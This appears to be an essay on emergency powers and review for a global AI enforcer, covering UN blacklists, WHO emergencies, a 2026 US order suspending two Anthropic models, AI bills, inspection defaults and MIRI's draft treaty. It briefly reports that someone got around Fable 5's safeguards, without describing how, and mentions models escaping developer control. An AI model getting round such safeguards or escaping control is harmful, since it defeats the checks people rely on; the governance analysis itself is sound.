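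A global enforcer could gain power in the same way. If it ordered governments to inspect every biology laboratory, the governments would carry out the inspections and receive most of the complaints, and few people would ask whether the enforcer still needed the power to order them.

### The blacklists

The Council also gained a new power over named individuals. A committee of all 15 members kept a list of people whom it linked to the Taliban or al-Qaeda, and it expanded the list rapidly after 2001. Every country had to freeze listed people's money and refuse to let them travel. They had no hearing before or after they were listed, and no court to appeal to. All 15 members had to agree to remove a name, including the member that had proposed listing it.

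Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with property in Europe, went on the UN sanctions list in October 2001. The EU froze his assets, and he sued. A lower EU court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a Security Council decision. The EU's highest court disagreed in September 2008. It said it could not cancel the UN listing but could review the European regulation that carried it out, and it found that the regulation violated Kadi's right to defend himself and his right to property.

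The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so the EU could correct the procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons for listing him, considered his reply, and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won again in 2010. The UN removed him from the list in October 2012, after almost 11 years.

By then, according to Kreuder-Sonnen, human rights groups, international lawyers, a group of like-minded states and the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had joined the campaign. In 2009 a Canadian judge compared a listed person's position to that of the accused man in Kafka's *The Trial*. The case concerned Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian stranded in Sudan, whose government would not give him a passport to fly home.

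The Council gave way in stages. In December 2009 it created an ombudsperson, an independent official who would examine requests for removal but could at first only report to the committee. In 2011 it changed the default, so that a name the ombudsperson recommends removing now comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them sends the case to the full Council. Before this change, one country could keep a person on the list by doing nothing, but now it needs support from others.

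This is one of the most encouraging examples of global review after the fact, but the ombudsperson covers only this UN sanctions list, cannot award compensation, and depends on governments to share the evidence.

Kreuder-Sonnen's theory is that the campaign succeeded because the harm to individuals was so visible and because the sense of crisis had faded by the time the dispute peaked, between 2006 and 2012. This is plausible but risks circular reasoning, because the main evidence that an argument persuaded people is often that its side won. The theory may also overstate the role of persuasion. Critics of the lists had good arguments for years before 2008 and got only small concessions. The European court added a practical threat, because the Council has no banks of its own and needed European governments to freeze the money, and those governments had to obey their court.

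If so, *Kadi* is less reassuring about a global enforcer. A court in Luxembourg could stop the EU from carrying out an enforcer's order, but it might have no EU action to block if the enforcer could cut off a data centre's power by itself.

### The WHO and the emergency trap

The WHO took new powers during the outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, in 2003. Without prior authorisation, it warned travellers to stay away from affected regions. It withdrew its warning about Toronto after a week of protests from Canadian officials. The outbreak ended that summer, and Kreuder-Sonnen believes the WHO's intervention saved lives.

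In 2005 the member states made many of these powers permanent in the International Health Regulations, but added two limits that the WHO had not faced in 2003. The WHO's director-general can now declare an international emergency even if the country where it started disagrees, but must consult a committee of experts first. The temporary recommendations that follow, on travel for instance, lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them.

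The WHO's next emergency was swine flu, which it declared a pandemic in June 2009. The disease turned out to be milder than many experts had feared. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger and pointed out that some of its advisers had ties to drug companies. The backlash led to several restrictions on its authority. In 2014, the WHO waited more than four months after health officials confirmed Ebola in Guinea before it declared an emergency. More than 11,000 people died in the epidemic. Budget cuts and poor local health systems contributed to the slow response, so it is hard to say how much the memory of swine flu mattered.

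An organisation like the WHO can fall into an emergency trap. Its special powers depend on declaring an emergency, so it has a reason to declare one early and often. If the danger doesn't appear, governments trust the organisation less and restrict its powers, and it may hesitate when the next real threat appears. A global enforcer would face a worse version of this trap, because any danger it prevented would look like a false alarm.

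Kreuder-Sonnen argues that the emergency powers of international organisations tend to become permanent, and that international conditions make this even more likely than it is within states. The two rollbacks are more encouraging, but both took years.

### One letter, two AI models

The most recent case involved no international organisation. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so the company offered it only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards.

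Three days later, on a Friday at 5:21 p.m., the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. *Anthropic's Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 (2026)* puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

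The order was an emergency power in the sense that matters for an enforcer, because it took effect without the usual checks, although no president had declared an emergency. The department normally publishes proposed export rules and invites comments. It can skip this process by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used such letters fairly often, mainly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never sent one that covered all foreigners worldwide.

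The government did not publish the letter or its reasons for the order. The public first learned of the order from Anthropic, and reporters later saw copies. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

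Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence.

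Both were a stretch. Someone who uses a model over the internet never receives a copy of it, and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many legislators thought the law didn't already cover it. Rozenshtein (2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*) still found the legal basis plausible on its face, partly because the regulations define controlled "technology" broadly enough that it might include some of a model's output.

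### How dangerous was Fable 5?

Both sides agreed that someone had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. Giving the government's side, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the problem. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He compared what the method made possible to a working cyberweapon and called the order a last resort.

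Anthropic called the problem narrow and minor. *Anthropic's Redeploying Fable 5 (2026)* reported after two weeks of testing that older and weaker models, including some from other companies, could produce the same results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

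Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the rival models it had tested, so others could check its claim fairly easily. The government's evidence stayed private. Officials had good reason to be nervous, since Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) includes a remark by the security researcher Peter Girnus that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

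Even on the government's account, the order was too broad. The danger was Chinese or Russian intelligence, but Canadian programmers and British hospitals lost access too. As Rozenshtein notes, controls that reach a company's foreign employees could also exclude some of the researchers it needs to fix the problem. The department may not have expected Anthropic to switch the models off for Americans. A global enforcer could make the same mistake by giving an order that looks narrow on paper but is impossible to carry out narrowly.

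### Which checks worked?

Nobody outside the executive branch had to approve the order in advance. It also had no expiry date. The copy Bloomberg saw, quoted in News Times (2026), applied "until further notice", so the models would have stayed offline unless someone acted.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer in California, asked a federal court to cancel the order. The company makes software for lawyers and had Canadian developers working from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court had little time to act, because the government lifted the controls a week later, while the case was still pending.

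A separate dispute suggests how long a ruling might have taken. In early March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a judge in California found the designation unlawful in late August. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that a parallel appeals court case was still going on in November.

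Congress only asked questions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), with 12 questions. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, whether he had followed the public notice process in the 2018 law, and what would persuade him to lift the order. These were the right questions, but a letter from four members can't compel an answer, and ignoring it would have had no automatic consequence.

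Negotiation ended the order. Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day, and on 26 June the department let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, though Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported method in more than 99 per cent of attempts but also refuses more harmless requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers found the safeguards extremely strong.

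On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on how it releases future models, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

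The 18-day shutdown was short compared with Kadi's 11 years, and the outcome may have been reasonable. But negotiation protects only people who have something to bargain with. Anthropic was worth $965 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to settle. The government had a reason too, because a long ban could have made investors doubt the whole American AI industry. Legion took no part in the negotiations. The centre that tested the new safeguard belongs to the Commerce Department, so the department was in effect reviewing its own order.

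The bargain also covered more than the original problem. Anthropic offered the government earlier access to its most capable new models, computing power for testing, and staff for joint research. Some of this continued work the two had been doing for nearly two years, and Anthropic may have wanted to do more of it anyway. But being able to switch off a company's main product gives a government an advantage when negotiating with that company about other things.

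In Kreuder-Sonnen's terms, the government rolled back the measure but kept the power. Lutnick wrote in his final letter that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter gave no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Meanwhile, Anthropic's rival OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had said that the government was not creating a mandatory licensing system, but a company that had watched what happened to Anthropic would probably hesitate to refuse such a request.

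A fixed expiry date might have helped without slowing the government down. If the order had lapsed after 14 days unless a judge renewed it, Lutnick could still have acted on the Friday evening, but by 26 June he would have had to show a judge why a worldwide ban was still necessary.

### Proposals to put the power into law

Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes it, the draft would let the government block a model only if:

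- the risk is foreseeable and imminent;
- it involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- it comes from a bioweapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control; and
- the Commerce Department makes its case to a federal court.

The court requirement checks the government before it acts. If nobody decides, the model stays available, which reverses the default of the June order. The draft also bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. That would prevent officials who lose under one law from turning to another, as the Trump administration did with its tariffs.

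Critics thought the draft protected companies too much. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. This is hard to dispute, since in June the department needed only a letter. Whether it is a fault depends partly on whether the June order was a mistake. If it was, a higher bar would have prevented it. But the word "imminent" creates a problem in other cases. If evaluators found that a model could help someone make a virus, but knew of no one trying to, a judge might reasonably decide that the danger was not imminent.

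A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side, so going to court need not take long. Getting the evidence is more likely to cause delay. The draft relies on evaluators whom the AI companies may pay, and it gives them 72 hours to report an imminent risk. It sets no standards or licensing for them, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

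Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides some state laws. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put existing proposals into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

By early December members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast the models' abilities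 grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This puts the prior check on the company rather than the government, so the model stays unreleased if the regulator does nothing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, Congress would be writing an improvised power into law and deciding its limits, as the WHO's member states did in 2005.

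Approval before release would reduce the need for emergency orders but not remove it. The government had reportedly approved Fable 5 before its release, and the dispute began three days later. A regulator would still need a way to withdraw a model quickly. The effect of that power would depend largely on how long a withdrawal could last, who could challenge it, and whether the regulator had to publish its reasons.

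These proposals are all American, but they would also affect people elsewhere. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European legislators called Washington's control over the models a "kill switch" and said that the EU needs its own AI. The June order also didn't cover Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic says could produce the same results, because a Chinese company makes it and the Commerce Department can't switch it off.

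## How can an international body act first and be checked soon after?

The US order that took two AI models offline in June 2026 stayed in force until the Commerce Department withdrew it. The UN blacklist became fairer once a name could be removed without every Security Council member's agreement. Both outcomes depended heavily on the default rule, which sets what happens when decision-makers don't act or can't agree. Arms-control negotiators have argued about such rules for decades, because if an inspection is delayed by a month of debate, the building may be empty by the time inspectors arrive.

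### Stopping an inspection or starting one

Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Article IX lets any member state demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any site in another member state. Preparations begin as soon as the request is in order. The treaty's Executive Council, a committee of member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and its discussions may not delay the inspectors.

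The Council may stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. The Council has 41 members, according to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. After an inspection, the Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request one. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

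The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, has nearly the opposite rule. According to the treaty text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, an on-site inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the treaty council's 51 members vote for it. Any country that suspects a secret nuclear test can request an inspection. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the council has 96 hours from the request to decide.

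| | Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Test-ban on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Votes needed to change that | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to start it |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Treaty in force | Yes, since 1997 | No |
| Inspections so far | None | None |

Suppose that on a council of 51, 25 members want an inspection, 10 oppose it, and 16 abstain to avoid offending anyone. Under the test-ban rule there is no inspection, because approval takes 30 votes. Under the chemical weapons rule the inspection goes ahead, because stopping it takes 39 votes. Abstaining therefore counts against the inspection under the first rule and in favor of it under the second, even if the 16 members intend neither.

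The test-ban rule changes once an inspection has begun. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days and continue unless a majority of the whole council votes within 72 hours to stop them. They must ask the council again before drilling underground for evidence. This division is sensible because it gives a country strong protection before inspectors arrive, but once 30 governments have found the suspicion serious, the country can't end the search by persuading a few of them to abstain.

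### Rules that nobody has used

Neither procedure has a track record. *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), from the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the chemical weapons treaty, confirms that no state has asked for a challenge inspection since 1997. States have instead asked the OPCW for less confrontational missions in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and elsewhere. For example, after a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to take samples in England rather than asking it to search a laboratory in Russia.

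A challenge is a public accusation, and a country that makes one will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. It may also be challenged in return. These are probably the main reasons nobody has tried it, and a favourable default doesn't remove them. The OPCW's own staff can't act instead, because only a member state can start an investigation (OPCW, 2025). A global enforcer that could open inspections by itself would avoid this problem, but its targets would lose the modest protection of requiring a government to put its name to the accusation.

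Even if no vote stops an inspection, inspectors can still be held up at an airport. By May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country, and 20 had given no usable answer about visas. More than half had not said which radio frequencies the inspectors could use. Members have a duty to arrange all this in advance, but many have seen no urgency in preparing for a kind of inspection that has never happened.

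A larger problem with the test-ban treaty is that its inspections can't begin until it takes effect. Under CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*, that happens 180 days after all 44 listed countries have ratified it. The United States, Russia and China are on the list and still refuse to ratify it, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). The treaty was still not in effect on the thirtieth anniversary of its signing, in September 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

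Supporters of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got around one veto in 1996. The conference that negotiated the treaty could adopt it only by consensus, and India refused, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. But they could not use a vote to remove the requirement that 44 specific countries ratify the treaty, so any one of those countries can still keep it from taking effect.

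### Sanctions that returned by default

The UN has used one default rule of this kind, against Iran. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the Security Council agreed to lift the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed new ones.

The negotiators solved this with a procedure called snapback. Any country in the deal could complain to the Council about a serious violation by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned, so a veto could restore sanctions instead of blocking them as it normally would.

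Britain, France and Germany made the complaint on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes, and the sanctions returned the next day.

The 30 days gave the Europeans something to bargain with. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran let nuclear inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but they judged that Iran had not done enough. They also knew that snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, which gave them a reason to use it before then, although a sunset clause usually restrains the holder of a power.

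Snapback left room for disputes about who could start it. The United States tried in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and 13 of the Council's 15 members said it no longer had the right. In 2025 the three European countries were still in the deal, but Russia and China argued that the sanctions were invalid because those countries had broken its terms themselves. The default rule formally restored the sanctions without needing anyone's agreement, but the UN still relies on governments to search ships and freeze bank accounts, and Russia and China would not cooperate.

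### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, believes that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025), by four MIRI researchers, contains a complete draft treaty to prevent this. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts dangerous AI development, possibly for decades.

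The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from late 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a declared building open to inspectors.

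An Executive Council governs the coalition and acts by consensus. It starts with two members, the United States and China. A technical body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall.

If waiting for the Council would be a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This holding action stops a threat from growing until the Council can review the change.

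### Day thirty

Suppose researchers discover a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing. On 1 March the Director-General lowers the limit on training from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³. The United States wants to keep the new limit, but China refuses because its companies are ahead in using the new method, so the old limit returns after 30 days.

Another rule in the draft makes this less alarming because it has the opposite default. Every training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The United States could therefore still block each Chinese run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations. China could block American runs in return, so the disagreement might stop nearly all large training for a while, which would suit the treaty's purpose.

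The lapse would do more harm with smaller runs. If the new method made a run of 10²¹ operations dangerous, the Director-General would have to lower the threshold for monitoring as well. Once that change lapsed, companies could carry out such runs with no inspector present. Research is even harder to hold back. If the Director-General forbids work on an idea for 30 days and the Council then disagrees, a scientist can publish the idea on the thirty-first day, and it can't be made secret again.

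The draft also leaves open whether the Director-General may issue the same change again when it lapses. If so, one official could keep a rule in force indefinitely against the wishes of a superpower, much as Brüning reissued the decree that the Reichstag had annulled. But the draft separately gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. If that veto covers emergency changes, China could cancel one on the first day, and the 30 days would be only a maximum. Scher and colleagues write that the body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed", which suggests they would accept this. Letting either superpower cancel an emergency change within hours would make the Director-General's power fairly safe from abuse, but useless against a danger that one of them doesn't want to stop.

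### Inspections that the suspect can refuse

Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's executive council votes to stop it. In their version, any member can request a challenge inspection, but the Council must approve it by consensus. The country concerned then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Both the accuser and the accused must agree to the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

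This system would be strict for most countries. If the United States and China suspected the closed hall in Brazil, they could order an inspection, and Brazil would have no vote. Twenty-four hours is probably too short to remove thousands of chips without anyone noticing, but it is long enough to delete the files on them.

China, however, would need America's consent to inspect a suspicious site in Nevada. So the only two countries that can refuse an inspection are the ones most able to build a superintelligence. Under the chemical weapons rule, the accused state could not vote, and the inspection would go ahead unless almost everyone else objected.

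The draft partly makes up for this. Inspectors would already have regular access to declared data centres, so challenge inspections are mainly for hidden ones. The American and Chinese intelligence services would keep searching for those, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned. The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. If the United States blocked an inspection in Nevada, China would have only a suspicion to act on, and the draft allows it to use force if it has credible evidence.

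### Who reviews a missile strike?

Under the draft, any member with credible evidence that someone is building a superintelligence, or is about to, may take "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. Except in an emergency, the member must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and it may not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or change a government. As soon as security permits, it must also publish a statement explaining what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop.

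The Council reviews every such action afterwards. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can reprimand the attacker, call for sanctions, make the attacker give up AI hardware, or even recommend Protective Actions against it.

On paper this is a strong form of review after the fact. Its value depends on who attacked whom:

- India bombs a data centre in Pakistan. Neither country sits on the Council, so the United States and China can judge the attack together, provided that neither insists on protecting a friend.
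- The United States bombs a data centre in Kazakhstan that turns out to have been forecasting the weather. The Council can condemn the strike only if the United States agrees that its own strike was wrong.
- The United States bombs a data centre in China. The victim and the attacker are now the only two judges, and they will almost certainly disagree.

An attack on China would also be the most dangerous of the three. Members promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions that meet the draft's conditions. The United States would claim that its strike met those conditions, China would deny it, and the Council could not settle the dispute. China could then treat the strike as an ordinary act of war by one nuclear power against another.

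The draft sets no deadline for the review and no default if the Council can't agree, so in practice the action stands. The same thing happens in most of the Council's other deadlocks, where the result favours the country under suspicion:

| Decision | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|
| Keep an emergency change after day 30 | The old rule returns |
| Approve a training run above 10²² operations | The run can't start |
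| Inspect a suspected site | No inspection |
| Find that a member broke the treaty | No finding |
| Find that a Protective Action was unjustified | No finding |

The obvious fix is to exclude the countries involved, as the chemical weapons treaty does, but on a council of two this would leave only China to judge the strike on Kazakhstan and nobody to judge the strike on China. The Council would first need more members. Scher and colleagues allow for that, although MIRI's *Summary* describes the membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. As long as the Council acts by consensus, each new member could also block a finding.

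### Why the authors chose this design

Scher and colleagues note that no such treaty can work unless the United States and China both join, and that neither is likely to hand its security to a body that can outvote it. The veto gives each a reason to sign. A small Council can also change the rules faster because fewer governments have to agree. Permanently relaxing the limits also takes consensus, so a company that wanted this would have to persuade both governments.

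The drafters think a government that believed someone was about to build a superintelligence would attack whether or not a treaty allowed it. They cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Permitting the use of force in the treaty, as "Protective Actions", should deter cheating by making the threat more credible, and it lets the drafters attach conditions. They also set short deadlines, in the hope that countries will wait for an answer before attacking. An accused state has to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The nuclear test-ban treaty, written in the 1990s, allows only 48 hours for an explanation, so the drafters could probably have set a shorter deadline.

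These are good reasons to give the United States and China each a veto over the limits on AI, but weaker reasons to let them block verdicts on their own attacks. A panel of judges and scientists from other countries could examine the attacker's public statement and secret evidence, and report within two weeks on whether the evidence was sound. The panel would need no power to punish anyone, and both countries would remain free to act. But a government that expected its evidence to be checked would have more reason to check it first, and a country attacked by mistake might be readier to accept compensation if neutral experts had confirmed that the mistake was honest.

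A superpower might still refuse to show the panel its intelligence. The panel could then report the refusal, which would be more than the Council could do under the present draft.

### Agreements kept ready for a crisis

No government has adopted MIRI's draft, and MIRI says the political will for it doesn't exist yet. It thinks an alarming accident or near miss might change this quickly. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, bases its strategy on that possibility. It argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding global rules on advanced AI close to impossible for now, and that only a crisis is likely to change this. It therefore recommends that governments negotiate "off-the-shelf" agreements before one happens.

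One example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. American officials had a full draft ready years before enough governments wanted one, so the final agreement came together fairly quickly. Snapback worked similarly because the Council had written the sanctions on Iran long before it needed to restore them.

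An agreement of this kind needs a fixed core that sets out the main duties and how to enforce them. It should also have separate modules, because nobody knows whether the crisis will be a frozen stock market or an AI-designed virus. Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to agree on "red lines", levels of risk that would trigger particular responses. At home, each government would prepare crisis powers that take effect under conditions defined in advance. It could then quickly demand data from companies or temporarily restrict AI systems, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency.

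The most obvious benefit of negotiating emergency powers early is speed. The terms may also be fairer, because a government that doesn't yet know whether it will be the accuser or the accused has a reason to protect both. And officials who have agreed on a list of powers before a crisis may find it harder to claim the kind of open-ended powers that the Security Council claimed in a panic in September 2001.

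Even if crossing a red line triggers the response automatically, somebody still has to decide whether the line has been crossed, and whoever controls the test for that in effect declares the emergency. An AI company and a government may disagree for weeks about whether a model helped someone design a pathogen.

Limits drafted in advance also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to a third each year. If governments adopted the paper's proposed ban on training above 10²⁴ operations three years after it was written, developers could stay just under the limit and still build a model that would have taken about 27 times as much computing when the ban was written. The Director-General could lower the limit, but the change would last only if both members of the Council agreed.

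Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best". They acknowledge that a finished draft may never be used, and that a response to a crisis can entrench existing inequalities by shutting poorer countries out of the decisions. Under MIRI's draft, for example, two countries would control rules that nearly 200 would have to follow. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite Covid to warn that even a global disaster may lead to little cooperation if governments blame one another for it. The same could easily happen after an AI disaster that began in an American or Chinese laboratory.

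If governments adopt a ready-made treaty in a crisis, they will have little time to fix it, so they would probably accept its review rules unchanged, including the one that lets the attacker block the council's verdict. Negotiators would have a better chance of adding a neutral panel now, while neither the United States nor China knows which of them will need it first.

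## Can checks keep up when AI acts in minutes or seconds?

The chemical weapons treaty and MIRI's draft set their deadlines in hours and days. These deadlines are probably short enough for a data centre that needs six weeks to train a dangerous model, but they would be far too long for malicious software that could reach most of the world's power stations in an afternoon. An enforcer that waits for approval is betting that the check will finish before the threat gets much worse, and simple arithmetic shows when that is a good bet.

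### When a check is worth the wait

The model below is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose an alarm goes off, and the threat is real with probability p. A real threat has already done harm H, which doubles every time period d until the enforcer acts. Acting on a false alarm does harm W, for example by destroying a vaccine laboratory. A check takes time T and catches a share c of the false alarms.

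On average, the check saves (1 − p)cW by preventing wrongful acts. It costs pH(2^(T/d) − 1), the extra harm that a real threat does while everyone waits. The check therefore pays if:

(1 − p)cW > pH(2^(T/d) − 1)

Suppose the alarm is as likely to be real as false (p = 0.5), the check catches 90 per cent of false alarms (c = 0.9), and a wrongful act does 100 times as much harm as the threat has done so far (W = 100, H = 1). The check then prevents 45 units of expected harm. Waiting for it adds 31.5 units if the harm doubles six times and 63.5 if it doubles seven times, so the check reduces expected harm overall if it takes less than about 6.5 doublings. That limit is about 6.5 hours if the harm doubles every hour and 6.5 minutes if it doubles every minute.

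The same numbers give a rough idea of which threats a real institution could handle, if an enforcer had to wait for a body that works at its speed:

| Time to decide | Body that works at this speed | The wait pays only if harm takes at least this long to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | South Korea's Assembly, voting down martial law | 23 minutes |
| 12 hours | Chemical weapons council, stopping an inspection | 1 hour 50 minutes |
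| 96 hours | Test-ban council, approving an inspection | 15 hours |
| 30 days | Council in MIRI's draft, reviewing an emergency change | 4.6 days |

These limits change surprisingly little even if mistakes do far more harm. If a wrongful act did a million times as much harm, the check would be worth its delay for up to about 26 doublings of the threat instead of 6.5. For a threat that doubles every minute, that is still less than half an hour, so a check that takes hours would be too slow.

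A quick, rough check can also be better than a slow, thorough one. A check that takes six doublings and catches 90 per cent of false alarms prevents 45 units of harm but adds 31.5 through delay, a net gain of 13.5. A check that takes one doubling and catches only 45 per cent prevents 22.5 units and adds 0.5, a net gain of 22.

The model leaves out several things, some of which favour waiting. For example, harm can't double forever, because a virus runs out of people to infect and malicious software runs out of computers. If a threat could never do more than 50 units of harm, waiting could add at most 24.5 units, and the check would be worthwhile however slow it was. The speed of a threat is therefore a poor reason to skip a check unless the threat is also very large.

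Other omitted factors favour acting at once. For example, a check can block an act that was needed. Suppose it wrongly blocks action against one real threat in 100, and each of those threats does 10,000 units of harm. That adds 50 units of harm on average, more than the 45 the check prevents, so the check would do more harm than good even if it were instantaneous. Letting the enforcer ask again as the evidence builds up would help, but only if there is time for a second request.

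The model also treats the number of false alarms as fixed. But an enforcer that expects no check may become careless, and people have more reason to try to use it against their enemies. If this doubled the number of false alarms, the break-even point would rise only to about 7.5 doublings. Much of the danger of unchecked power, though, is that it becomes permanent, which could do more damage than all the individual mistakes put together. The model leaves this out because it counts each wrongful act separately.

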